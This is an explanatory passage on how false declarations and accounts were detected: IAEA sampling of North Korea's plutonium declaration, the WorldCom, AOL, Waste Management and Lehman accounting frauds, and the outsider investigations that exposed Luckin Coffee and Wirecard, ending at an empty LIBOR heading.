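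The agency's board of governors looked at the pictures in a closed session. On 25 February it called the access "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. In the announcement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea accused the agency of acting for the United States, which was then holding military exercises with South Korea. It said that accepting the inspection would legitimise American spying and begin to expose all its military bases.

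North Korea had some reason to worry about a hostile country choosing which of its military sites inspectors should enter, and Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. But the objection did not apply to the main evidence. The inconsistencies came from the samples and had appeared in July 1992, before the agency had the satellite pictures.

On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The formal grounds were that the country had denied access and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The board did not state how much plutonium was missing.

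The Security Council asked North Korea to comply in May 1993, with China and Pakistan abstaining. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. It still refused the special inspection. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), inspectors who came in August to check the declared plants could do only part of their work.

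The first sign that the declaration was false came two months after North Korea made it, about three years after the earliest undeclared reprocessing campaign. Confirmation is harder to date because, although the IAEA had concluded by early 1993 that the declaration did not fit the evidence, North Korea has never admitted this and nobody has confirmed how much plutonium it left out.

### Grams or kilograms

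The measurements were ratios, so they could show that the declared figure was wrong but not what the true figure was. A swipe gives the same age and isotope mix whether 10 g or 10 kg of plutonium passed through the glove box. The IAEA needed only a few samples that could not have come from one reprocessing campaign to refute the declaration, but it would have had to account for all the fuel or all the waste to establish the total.

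IAEA inspectors worked out two scenarios that fitted the inconsistencies. In one, North Korea had processed more fuel from its research reactor than it declared. This would have breached the accounting rules but added at most a few tens of grams of plutonium, an amount with little military significance. In the other, it had secretly removed more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have added several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

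Albright's estimate for the second scenario starts from a reactor shutdown in 1989. Les Aspin, the US defence secretary, said in December 1993 that the shutdown had lasted 100 days, but another American official later put it closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with British ones of similar design and concluded that North Korea could have replaced half to all of the fuel, or 25 to 50 t. The isotope mix in the IAEA's samples implied about 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne. The replaced fuel would then have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, of which the plant might have recovered 90%, or 6 to 13 kg.

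The samples determine only the plutonium per tonne of fuel. The number of tonnes depends on the length of a shutdown that intelligence agencies had observed from outside and on how many unloading machines North Korea owned. The top of the range is also possible only if the reactor averaged about 55% of full power from 1986 to 1989, although an American official said it had run poorly for its first year and a half.

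Albright regarded 6 to 13 kg as an upper bound and the roughly 100 g that North Korea declared as a lower bound. He warned that analysts had a reason to estimate high, because nobody wanted to underestimate its stock.

### The fuel rods of 1994

The fuel still in the reactor might have narrowed the range. If North Korea had told the truth, nearly all the rods had been in the core since 1986. If it had replaced the fuel in 1989, they had been there for only five years. Inspectors could measure a rod's irradiation, but fuel near the centre of the core gets several times as much as fuel at the edge. A lightly irradiated rod might have been loaded in 1989, or it might have spent eight years at the edge. The IAEA needed a few hundred rods from known positions to tell the difference.

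In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor before the agency had arranged any checks. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but did not let them choose fuel rods for later measurement. It had said the work would take two months, but with a new machine and crews working round the clock, it removed almost half the fuel by 27 May and nearly all of it by the middle of June.

North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods once they were in the storage pond. The IAEA rejected the offer because nobody could verify where in the core each rod had been, so it would have had to rely on North Korea's word in a measurement meant to check North Korea's claims. In a letter that the UN Security Council (1994) circulated in June, North Korea argued that its method of unloading allowed the positions to be reconstructed. The British government sided with the IAEA, according to a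 minister's answer in the UK Parliament (1994).

### Why nobody settled the amount

The unloaded fuel contained roughly 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. Preventing North Korea from separating it became more urgent than establishing how much plutonium the country had separated in the past. The United States moved towards sanctions, and North Korea warned that they would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its plants in return for two modern reactors and fuel oil.

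The agreement postponed access to the suspected waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer estimated was at least five to seven years away. He writes that the United States had in effect decided it could tolerate uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further separation. Critics said North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started, but they had no credible alternative.

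The delay also put the remaining evidence at risk. Talks in 1996 on preserving the information needed to check the declaration made no progress, according to the UN Security Council (1996). By 2000 the expected date for inspections had slipped to about 2004, David Albright told a meeting (Albright and Wolfsthal 2000, *Presentations by David Albright*). North Korea ended the agency's monitoring at the end of 2002, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007). In 2003 North Korea restarted the reactor and separated the plutonium from the 1994 fuel.

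Later production has made the old discrepancy less important. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) estimates that North Korea had 40.4 ± 8 kg of plutonium in 2020 if it did not replace the reactor fuel in 1989, and 45.7 ± 9.5 kg if it replaced all of it. The difference of about 5 kg is smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. The paper's main scenario assumes no early replacement and treats the extra plutonium as a separate possibility, almost 30 years after the declaration.

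They also describe a measurement that could still help. The reactor's core is built of graphite blocks that stay in place when the fuel is replaced. Neutrons slowly alter the isotope ratios of trace impurities in the graphite, such as boron, so samples from many points would show how many neutrons the core had received in its lifetime, and from that how much plutonium it had made. Researchers have tested the method on graphite from a British reactor. In North Korea it would give the total made since 1986, so finding the figure for 1989 would require subtracting the plutonium in all the later fuel. The method also requires samples from inside the reactor, and the IAEA (2010) reported that it had had no inspectors in the country since April 2009.

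## WorldCom and other frauds built on reclassified expenses

WorldCom, an American telephone and internet company, recorded nearly all its costs but misclassified billions of dollars of them. From 1999 to early 2002, its finance staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries, most of them to make running costs look smaller. The company disclosed part of this on 25 June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

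Three directors new to the board, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, then investigated. In *Report of Investigation* (2003), they reconstructed the entries from company records but could not interview chief executive Bernard Ebbers, finance chief Scott Sullivan or controller David Myers. The amounts are therefore better established than what each man knew, especially in Ebbers's case.

### How an expense becomes an asset

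A company's profit for a year is its revenue minus that year's expenses. Wages, rent and phone bills count in full at once. When the company buys a machine that will last ten years, it "capitalises" the price, which means recording it as an asset, and deducts a tenth of it from profit each year as depreciation.

Suppose a company pays a $1 billion phone bill but records it as the purchase of a machine, with the cost spread evenly over ten years. Its profit for the year falls by $100 million instead of $1 billion, so it overstates profit by $900 million. Its bank balance falls by $1 billion either way. The remaining $900 million reduces profit over the next nine years. If the company does the same every year, it overstates profit by $800 million in the second year, $700 million in the third and not at all in the tenth, when it is deducting instalments for ten bills at once. To keep the overstatement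 steady, it has to reclassify more each year.

Companies also report EBITDA, which means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, a cost relabelled as capital spending never reduces it. In its June announcement, WorldCom (2002) put its 2001 EBITDA at $6.3 billion without the improper transfers, compared with the figure of about $9.4 billion it had originally reported.

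### Line costs and the 42% ratio

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other carriers for using their networks. When a customer in Chicago phoned Paris, WorldCom might owe money to a local American company and a French one. Line costs made up about half of its expenses, and investors watched the ratio of line costs to revenue. In 2001 WorldCom reported a ratio of about 42% every quarter, when the true figure was typically above 50%.

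WorldCom had signed long leases for network capacity in the late 1990s, expecting traffic to boom. Traffic grew much less than expected, competitors cut their prices, and the leases carried heavy penalties for leaving early. Ebbers had promised investors double-digit growth. He had also borrowed against his WorldCom shares, so a falling share price threatened his own finances.

At first Sullivan's staff used reserves to reduce reported line costs. Other carriers often billed WorldCom months late, so the company estimated each month's line costs, counted them as an expense immediately and set up a reserve for the bills. If it had reserved $100 million and the bills came to $92 million, it could properly release the spare $8 million, which reduced the line costs it reported in the quarter of the release. In 1999 and 2000 the staff released reserves without checking whether there was a surplus.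 They also held back real surpluses to release in bad quarters, and offset line costs with reserves meant for taxes and bad debts.

Releasing a reserve did not remove the bill it was set aside to cover, so the method had a limit. According to a complaint by the SEC, the American securities regulator, senior managers eventually decided that drawing down the reserves any further was too likely to expose them.

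In July 2000 a manager named Tony Minert suggested treating the cost of idle capacity as an asset. Myers and Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, told him that accounting rules did not support this. In April 2001 the managers who ran the network reported that they had cut costs as far as they could and were still far from the target. Nine days later WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%. Finance staff had moved $544 million of line costs into an asset account for construction projects, under the name "prepaid capacity", and had released another $227 million of reserves.

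The table shows how much the staff took off line costs each quarter, in millions of dollars, according to Beresford and colleagues.

| Quarter | Reserve releases and similar entries | Transfers to asset accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1999 Q2 | 40 | – |
| 1999 Q3 | 131 | – |
| 1999 Q4 | 329 | – |
| 2000 Q1 | 493 | – |
| 2000 Q2 | 679 | – |
| 2000 Q3 | 828 | – |
| 2000 Q4 | 797 | – |
| 2001 Q1 | 227 | 544 |
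| 2001 Q2 | 50 | 560 |
| 2001 Q3 | – | 743 |
| 2001 Q4 | 100 | 841 |
| 2002 Q1 | – | 818 |

WorldCom first announced that it had transferred $3.85 billion in expenses to capital accounts over the previous five quarters. It said it had treated another $14.7 billion of its 2001 line costs as ordinary expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*, so it had relabelled about one dollar in six of that year's line costs. This turned a $662 million loss for 2001 into a $2.4 billion profit, according to the Time article *Cynthia Cooper*.

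Hiding the false entries required further changes to the company's records. In August 2001 the outside auditors planned to examine the construction account, so an accounting director moved the $544 million out and recorded it as ten fibre-optic assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Staff labelled these "SS Capacity", and investigators were told that "SS" stood for Scott Sullivan. In September managers had the 2001 budget for line costs cut retroactively by $2.7 billion, because reported costs were now suspiciously far below it.

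### Employees who objected

Dozens of people had to handle the entries or adjust reports to fit them, and several refused. In 2000 Timothy Schneberger, who managed international network costs, refused to release $370 million of reserves or give Myers and Yates the account number. Another accountant got the number from a junior analyst in his group, and the entry went through. The finance head of the wireless division repeatedly refused to take $150 million off her costs, so headquarters made that entry without her.

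By early 2002 nobody in the group that kept the asset list would book the transfers. Brian Higgins, who worked on capital spending reports, told his boss that he would not take part. The boss then did the allocation himself, because losing his job might have endangered his immigration status.

These refusals rarely stopped an entry, because headquarters staff could post it themselves. None of the objectors went to the board or a regulator. Many feared for their jobs, and some assumed that Sullivan, whom a business magazine had named an outstanding finance chief, must have found a legitimate loophole. Employees could have gone to the internal audit department, but they knew it reported mostly to Sullivan.

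Steven Brabbs, a finance director in Britain, came closest to exposing the problem. Headquarters had reduced his unit's line costs by $33.6 million after he closed the books, and nobody would properly explain why. He questioned the entry for months. In October 2000 the British office of Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's outside auditor, passed his complaint to its American colleagues, who asked WorldCom's managers about it and apparently accepted their answer.

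### What Andersen checked

Andersen rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but judged fraud unlikely. It concentrated on whether the company had adequate controls, and relied on those that seemed sound instead of testing large numbers of entries. In June 2001 its team met to consider how managers might falsify the accounts. The team identified improperly capitalising costs as one possibility but concluded that its existing tests covered the risk.

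WorldCom's auditor, Andersen, checked capital spending by sampling approved projects and looking at an invoice or similar document for each. This test can show that an approved project is real, but it cannot find an asset that belongs to no project, because that asset is never in the sample. Tracing total capital spending back to approved projects would have left billions of dollars unexplained.

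Andersen's software checked for unusual changes between quarters and found none, which reassured the auditors. But the managers had chosen the accounting entries to keep the ratio of costs to revenue constant, which was itself unusual in an industry where prices were collapsing.

The auditors also had contradictory numbers in their own files. One set of papers showed $2.7 billion leaving the construction account in the first nine months of 2001, while a schedule from WorldCom showed $5.6 billion. On its 2000 tax return, WorldCom had deducted $688 million of line costs that were missing from the expenses it reported to investors, so that the costs would lower its taxes without lowering its reported profit. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that Andersen had asked about either discrepancy.

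WorldCom's staff also obstructed the auditors by altering documents and repeatedly refusing them access to the computerised ledger, which contained the entries. Andersen said Sullivan had never handed over material it requested. One analyst told Time, "That's like a police officer saying the criminal didn't turn himself in." The criticism is fair, because Andersen could have reported the refusals to the board's audit committee and did not.

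### The internal audit of 2002

Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which mostly reviewed operations and left the financial statements to Andersen. Her staff had come across the transfers once before, in late 2001, when they received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending to "Corporate", compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire network. A manager asked what the corporate projects were. The final chart showed only $174 million for Corporate, with a footnote excluding the rest, and the auditors moved on.

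In May 2002, a month after Ebbers had resigned, Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit and widened it to include accounting. Accounts differ on why. An accounting director had sent her department an article about a former employee's complaints, Sullivan had recently screamed at her over another audit, and the SEC had started asking questions. The SEC's 7 March letter to WorldCom is in the record of the House Financial Services Committee's *Wrong Numbers*.

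On 29 May the auditors asked the head of capital reporting why his reports did not match. He blamed "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard, and said it came to about $800 million a quarter. He claimed not to understand it and sent them to Myers, who suggested by email that they spend their time on something else.

About a week later Cooper told Sullivan that her team was trying to reconcile a $3 billion gap between two measures of capital spending, one based on cash and the other on the accounts. He explained that the difference was capitalised line costs and asked her to wait until the third quarter, because managers needed to "clean up" some matters in a restructuring. Cooper ignored the request. Sullivan seems to have planned to write off the false assets in a large one-time charge, where they would have attracted little notice.

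Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, got into the computerised ledger and soon found an entry. The amounts were huge and round. In comments quoted by CFO magazine, Cooper said tracing them was harder because they had moved through as many as three accounts before being split among many assets.

On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for documents to support the entries. Betty Vinson, who had made some of them, said she did not know what they were for and that Yates or Myers would have the documents. Yates said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted that he had no supporting documents, would not create any, and had found the entries hard to stop once they began.

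Sullivan defended the entries by arguing that WorldCom had leased capacity for future customers and should record the cost when those customers brought in revenue. Matching costs to revenue is a real accounting principle, and some directors found the argument reasonable. But the lease payments covered capacity for the period when WorldCom held it, whether or not customers used it. The amounts did not fit his explanation either. Managers had identified at most $971 million of costs that the company might defer in 2001, but it capitalised $2.7 billion, some of it as furniture. KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as auditor, rejected the argument, and Andersen withdrew its approval of the 2001 accounts. The board fired Sullivan, Myers resigned, and WorldCom publicly disclosed the improper entries on 25 June.

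WorldCom first made improper cuts to its reported line costs three years before it disclosed the fraud, and first transferred line costs to assets 14 months before. Brabbs's complaint in 2000 reached only the company and its auditor, so it did not alert regulators or investors. The SEC had questions by March 2002, when it sent its letter, but Cooper's team found the proof, less than four weeks after first hearing of prepaid capacity.

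### A measure that ignores the label

Unlike invented revenue, a reclassified expense is a real cost that has to appear somewhere in the accounts, so adding up all the places where it could appear gives the true total. For the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom published line costs of $4.108 billion and capital spending of $2.235 billion, a total of $6.343 billion. The true figures were $4.879 billion and $1.691 billion, a total of $6.570 billion. Moving $544 million from line costs to capital spending did not change the total. The $227 million difference is exactly the amount of the reserve release, which reduced an estimate of future bills and moved no cash.

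Investors can make a similar check with free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. Moving a phone bill into capital spending raises both the cash the business seems to generate and its capital spending by the same amount, so free cash flow stays the same. But investors cannot tell from it which label is right, because a company that is honestly building a large network also spends much more cash than its profits suggest.

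Another clue came from Nortel, an equipment maker, whose sales representatives complained that they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's capital spending. They were probably comparing their orders with published figures that included billions of dollars in fees paid to other phone companies. Investors could not make this comparison because they did not have Nortel's order book. As late as December 2001, one analyst praised WorldCom's growth as better than that of most competitors.

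### AOL, Waste Management and Lehman Brothers

In the mid-1990s, the internet provider AOL recorded much of the cost of recruiting subscribers, including the free disks it mailed out, as an asset and spread the cost over up to two years. Accounting rules allow this for some advertising if a company can show that the resulting customers will pay back the cost, which the SEC thought AOL could not do in such a new and unstable market. Without the deferral, AOL would have reported losses instead of profits in six of the eight quarters at issue. It had disclosed the practice, so critics could see the growing asset on its balance sheet. AOL wrote off $385 million in 1996 and paid a $3.5 million penalty in 2000 without admitting wrongdoing.

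Waste Management, a rubbish collection company, owned real trucks and other equipment but recorded too little of their cost each year. Its executives lengthened the period over which it depreciated the assets and assumed that it could sell them for more at the end. For example, a $150,000 truck that lasts eight years and is then worthless costs $18,750 a year. If the company assumes ten years and a resale value of $30,000, the recorded cost falls to $12,000. A new chief executive ordered a review in 1997, and the company then cut its past reported profits by about $1.7 billion. Andersen was the auditor here too, but it had found many of the errors and approved the accounts anyway. Comparing the assumed lives with the ages at which the company replaced its trucks would have been a better check than looking at the year's cash payments, since the company might have paid for a truck years before.

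Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, recorded some of its borrowing as sales. Banks often borrow by handing over bonds for cash and promising to buy them back a few days later. The bonds normally stay on the bank's balance sheet, and the cash appears as a debt. In what it called Repo 105 transactions, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash and used the excess as grounds for recording a sale. It then paid off other debts with the cash, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller on the day it reported them. Days later it borrowed again to buy the bonds back. Repo 105 removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of May 2008.

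Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive, raised concerns about the bank's accounts in May 2008 and told its auditor, Ernst & Young, about Repo 105 in June. The public learned of it only in March 2010, when a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner published his report. Lehman's average debt over the quarter would have revealed the pattern, but the bank had to publish only its balance on the last day. Checking its cash or debts on that day would not have exposed the practice, because the cash had really arrived and the bank had really paid off the debts.

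## Wirecard, Luckin Coffee and the outsiders who exposed them

The German payments company Wirecard and the Chinese coffee chain Luckin reported sales that never took place, whereas WorldCom had mislabelled real costs. In both cases outsiders publicly accused the company, and some of them stood to profit if its share price fell. Luckin admitted its fraud two months after the accusation. Wirecard did not collapse until almost 17 months after the Financial Times (FT) first published evidence from inside the company.

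### Betting against a company

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. Someone who borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $50 receives $50,000. If the price falls to $20, buying them back costs $20,000, for a profit of $30,000 before borrowing fees. If the price rises to $100, the short seller loses $50,000, and the potential loss has no upper limit.

Short sellers have a reason to look for fraud, because shares usually collapse when a company's accounts turn out to be false. The possible profit can pay for research that few ordinary shareholders would fund. But a short seller who is right too early can still lose money. Wirecard's share price rose more than fourfold between the spring of 2015, when the FT began to question its accounts, and its peak in September 2018. Someone who had sold 1,000 borrowed shares at €40 would have been down about €150,000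 at the peak.

A false accusation can also make money, and faster than a true one. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, who had lost money betting against the American technology company Emulex, sent out a fake press release announcing that the chief executive had resigned and that the company was correcting its past profits. The shares lost more than half their value before Emulex could deny it. Jakob made about $240,000 and went to prison.

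*Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that short selling rose steadily in the 19 months before the public learned of false accounts, especially when the misconduct was severe. It covered companies whose misconduct had come to light, so it is weak evidence of how often short sellers suspect honest ones. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) looked for false alarms among 1,720 attacks published under pseudonyms against medium-sized and large companies. Share prices typically fell and then rebounded sharply, which Mitts thought was probably the result of manipulative trading. An anonymous attack therefore deserves suspicion, but its evidence may still be good, as it was with Luckin.

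### Filming 620 coffee shops

On 31 January 2020 the short-selling firm Muddy Waters Research posted an anonymous 89-page report that called Luckin a fraud. Muddy Waters said it found the work credible and disclosed that it was betting against Luckin's shares, which fell 11% that day, according to The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020).

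Luckin had about 4,500 shops and had been listed on Nasdaq since May 2019. It reported that its average shop sold 444 items a day in the third quarter of 2019, and its sales forecast for the fourth quarter implied 483 to 506 a day.

The anonymous report *Luckin Coffee* (2020) tested these figures with 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff, who sat in the shops, filmed the collection counter and counted customers picking up orders and paper bags leaving with couriers. They tried to film 1,832 full days but threw out 851, mostly because more than ten minutes of footage was missing. That left 981 days at 620 shops, or 11,260 hours of video.

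The shops averaged 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 at weekends. Some close at weekends, so the average shop opens on 1.79 weekend days a week. The daily average over the whole week is

(5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) / 7 = 230 orders

At 1.14 items per order, that comes to 263 items a day. Luckin's third-quarter figure was 69% higher, and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast was 88% higher.

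A sample of 620 shops can test a total for 4,500 because the average of many shops varies much less than individual shops do. Individual counts ran from about 20 orders a day to more than 1,100. If the standard deviation between shops was 150 orders, the standard error of the sample average was 150/√620, or about 6 orders, so chance would rarely shift the average by more than 12. To sell 483 items a day, the average shop would have needed 424 orders, 194 more than the observers counted on average.

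A sample of unusually quiet shops would have been a more serious problem than random sampling error. The researchers matched their sample to the chain by city and type of location. Shanghai had 12% of the chain's shops and 13% of the filmed days, and office buildings had 56% of the shops and 60% of the days. Shops open by May 2019 were over-represented, making up 59% of the chain but 77% of the filmed days. Established shops probably sell more than new ones, so this bias should have favoured Luckin.

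The filming began only in the fourth quarter, which weakens the comparison with the third. The researchers therefore compared how many people per shop opened Luckin's app each day. In the third quarter the number was 11% lower than during the filming, so the shops were unlikely to have been busier that quarter.

The researchers also found that Luckin was hiding its order numbers. Customers order through the app and receive a pick-up number. Each shop's numbers used to run in sequence, so anyone could estimate its daily orders by buying the first and last coffee of the day and subtracting one number from the other. A notice to shop managers said that from 23 November 2019 the numbers would skip at random. On 151 of the filmed days, the researchers also placed an order at opening and closing time. The pick-up numbers implied an average of 106 more orders a day than people had collected. A company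 might scramble its numbers to keep sales figures from competitors, so the skipping alone would not have proved fraud.

Luckin denied the allegations. A rival short seller, Citron Research, defended the company, according to Ding (2020), in *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*.

### Luckin's admission

On 2 April 2020 Luckin announced that its chief operating officer, Liu Jian, and several employees under him had apparently fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales. It told investors not to rely on its earlier accounts, as Fortune (2020) reported. Its internal investigation later found that the company had inflated its sales by 2.12 billion yuan, with 0.25 billion in the second quarter of 2019, 0.70 billion in the third and 1.17 billion in the fourth, according to Luckin Coffee's *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation* (2020).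 The board dismissed Liu and the chief executive, Qian Zhiya.

These figures can be used to check the filmed study, which put the real price of an item at about 10 yuan, not the 11.2 Luckin claimed. Selling 263 items a day at 10 yuan each in an average of 4,094 shops for 90 days brings in 0.97 billion yuan. Luckin had forecast 2.1 to 2.2 billion, so the study implied that about 1.1 to 1.2 billion would be false. That is close to the 1.17 billion that investigators found, but partly by luck, because the estimate uses Luckin's forecast rather than the sales it finally booked. The study also dated the start of the fraud to the third quarter, but it had begun in April.

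According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting* (2020), Luckin overstated its third-quarter revenue by about 45%. That percentage appears to be a share of reported revenue. If so, only 55 of every 100 yuan reported was real, and Luckin reported about 82% more than it sold. The study's figures for that quarter give a similar overstatement of 90%, based on 69% too many items at prices 12.3% too high.

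Luckin's staff made the sales look real by moving money. In one scheme, they sent funds to the payment accounts of employees, relatives and others, who used the money to buy coffee coupons. Staff then recorded orders that nobody had placed. According to Restaurant Business, most of the false orders came from a larger scheme in which shell companies signed sham contracts to buy coupons in bulk. Employees also inflated expenses by more than $190 million, created a false operations database and altered bank records. The filmed study had already compared Luckin's reported advertising costs with outside tracking of its advertisements and suggested that the company was sending money out as advertising and bringing it back as sales.

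The study had also raised questions about Wang Baiyin, a business associate of Luckin's chairman, Lu Zhengyao. The investigators found that Wang controlled some of the companies involved in the false sales. They reached no conclusion on whether Lu was culpable, according to Caixin Global's *Luckin Coffee Probe Confirms Scope of Financial Reporting Fraud* (2020), though the board asked him to resign.

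Luckin paid its penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. The SEC credits the discovery to the annual external audit. The auditors were finishing their work just after a widely read report had shown where to look, so the filmed study probably helped, but the SEC's account doesn't establish that. The first signal came ten months after the fraud began, and confirmation a year after it began.

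### Wirecard's partners and trustees

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants and belonged to the DAX, Germany's index of its largest listed companies. It said that in parts of Asia it referred customers to three partner companies, based in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which processed the customers' payments and owed Wirecard a commission. The three partners accounted for most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*.

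Wirecard said that the partners paid the commissions to trustees rather than into its own bank accounts, and that the trustees held the money as security against failed transactions. By 2020 the supposed balance had reached €1.9 billion, and Wirecard counted it as cash. Schirp & Partner, a law firm acting for investors, argues that the auditor should have made Wirecard list the money under "other assets". Moving it would have left total assets unchanged, but investors would have seen how little cash Wirecard controlled directly. The law firm has an interest in blaming the auditor, but its point about investors is sound.

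### The lawyer, the newspaper and the regulator

The FT journalist Dan McCrum began writing about oddities in Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In 2018 finance staff in Singapore told Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for Asia, about suspected forgery, and he started an internal inquiry. Wirecard forced him out that autumn, and he passed documents to the FT. From 30 January 2019 the newspaper reported backdated contracts and money moving in circles to inflate revenue, all of which Wirecard denied.

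Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded on 18 February 2019 by banning new short positions in Wirecard shares for two months, citing a threat to market confidence. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation.

BaFin's suspicion had some basis. Short sellers had published an anonymous attack on Wirecard in 2016, and some traders seemed to have known about FT articles in advance. An outside law firm hired by the FT found no collusion, and prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020. The contracts could have been forged whether or not traders knew about the articles, and BaFin could have investigated both questions at once.

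The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a body separate from BaFin, normally examined company accounts first, and BaFin could take over if it had substantial doubts. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that FREP had missed warnings in the international press and failed to select Wirecard's 2015 to 2017 accounts for examination. BaFin asked FREP to examine the 2018 half-year accounts, but neither body extended the examination to the partner business until October 2019.

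ESMA also found that the two bodies disagreed about their roles in cases of fraud. BaFin's accounting team sometimes did not know about critical articles, even when the share price had fallen sharply after they appeared. Members of its market abuse team, which was supposed to gather intelligence on risky companies, had traded Wirecard securities. The reviewers say they tried to set aside hindsight. They did not assess the ban on short selling.

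In October 2019 the FT published documents about the partner business. It had contacted 34 customers named in them and found that some had closed down and others denied any relationship. This was the closest any outsider came to a Luckin-style count, because reporters can check customers directly, as they can coffee shops.

### KPMG and the banks in Manila

Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG that month to examine the allegations. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the firm did not receive the transaction data for 2016 to 2018, the partners' contracts with merchants, or bank statements and confirmations for the trustee accounts. For 2016 and 2017, Wirecard had no database of its own covering the business that supplied most of its profit, so KPMG depended on the partners, who did not cooperate.

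Shortly after the audit began, a trustee in charge of key accounts resigned and stopped answering questions, as The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020) recounts. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. It blamed the pandemic for the late documents, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*, but the audit had started months before the pandemic reached Germany.

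On 28 April 2020 Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of false accounts, although KPMG had been unable to establish whether the partner revenue existed. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) maintained that the revenue had passed the standard of an ordinary annual audit, and pointed to balance confirmations from the partners and trustees. These were weak evidence without confirmation from a bank, because anyone inventing the business would have needed the partners and trustees to cooperate.

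Wirecard's auditor, EY, had documents showing €1.9 billion of the company's money at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. In June 2020 both banks finally replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts on 18 June, and the Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the money was missing and filed for insolvency three days later.

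### Why Wirecard lasted longer

Luckin's false sales supposedly took place in shops open to the public, so anyone with enough patience and staff could count the customers. The company could do little to stop them except ask them to leave. If Luckin had invented a wholesale business run by partners abroad, investigators would have had no shops to film.

Wirecard's false revenue existed only in documents. Journalists could not check the bank accounts supposedly holding the money, because banks do not tell them whether a company has an account, and these accounts were said to be in a trustee's name. EY, Wirecard's auditor, could have asked the banks to confirm the balances, as auditors routinely do. After the collapse, the FT reported that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank about money supposedly held there, and had relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard.

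The authorities also treated the accusers differently. American regulators did not obstruct Luckin's. In Germany, the short-selling ban suggested to investors that the regulator distrusted the accusers more than the company, and the criminal complaint made further reporting riskier. The ban lasted only two months, so it cannot explain most of the delay, which was due more to the missing bank confirmations.

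The Munich prosecutors' case covers false Wirecard accounts from 2015 on. If the FT's report of January 2019 was the first signal, it came more than three years after the false accounts began, and confirmation came after about five years. The FT's 2015 articles questioning the accounts could count as an earlier signal, but they did so without documents from inside the company.

### The Munich trial

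The trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers began in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue and keeping a loss-making company alive with bank loans, and put the damage at about €3 billion. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. The former chief accountant denies taking part. Jan Marsalek, the board member who oversaw sales, disappeared in 2020.

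Braun says he is innocent, that the partner business was real, and that Marsalek and others diverted the profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign of the business and no evidence of the diversion, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The court also warned Braun that it could confiscate almost €39 million from him if it convicts him.

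Krone's *Wirecard-Urteil soll am 14. Jänner fallen* reports that by early December 2026 the court had sat for 298 days and heard more than 240 witnesses and experts. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the date could slip. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, the course of the trial has ruled out acquittals, and the missing money amounts to €1.7 billion, slightly less than the company announced in 2020. Braun intends to address the court for a full day before the verdict.

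## LIBOR and the unverified estimates of banks

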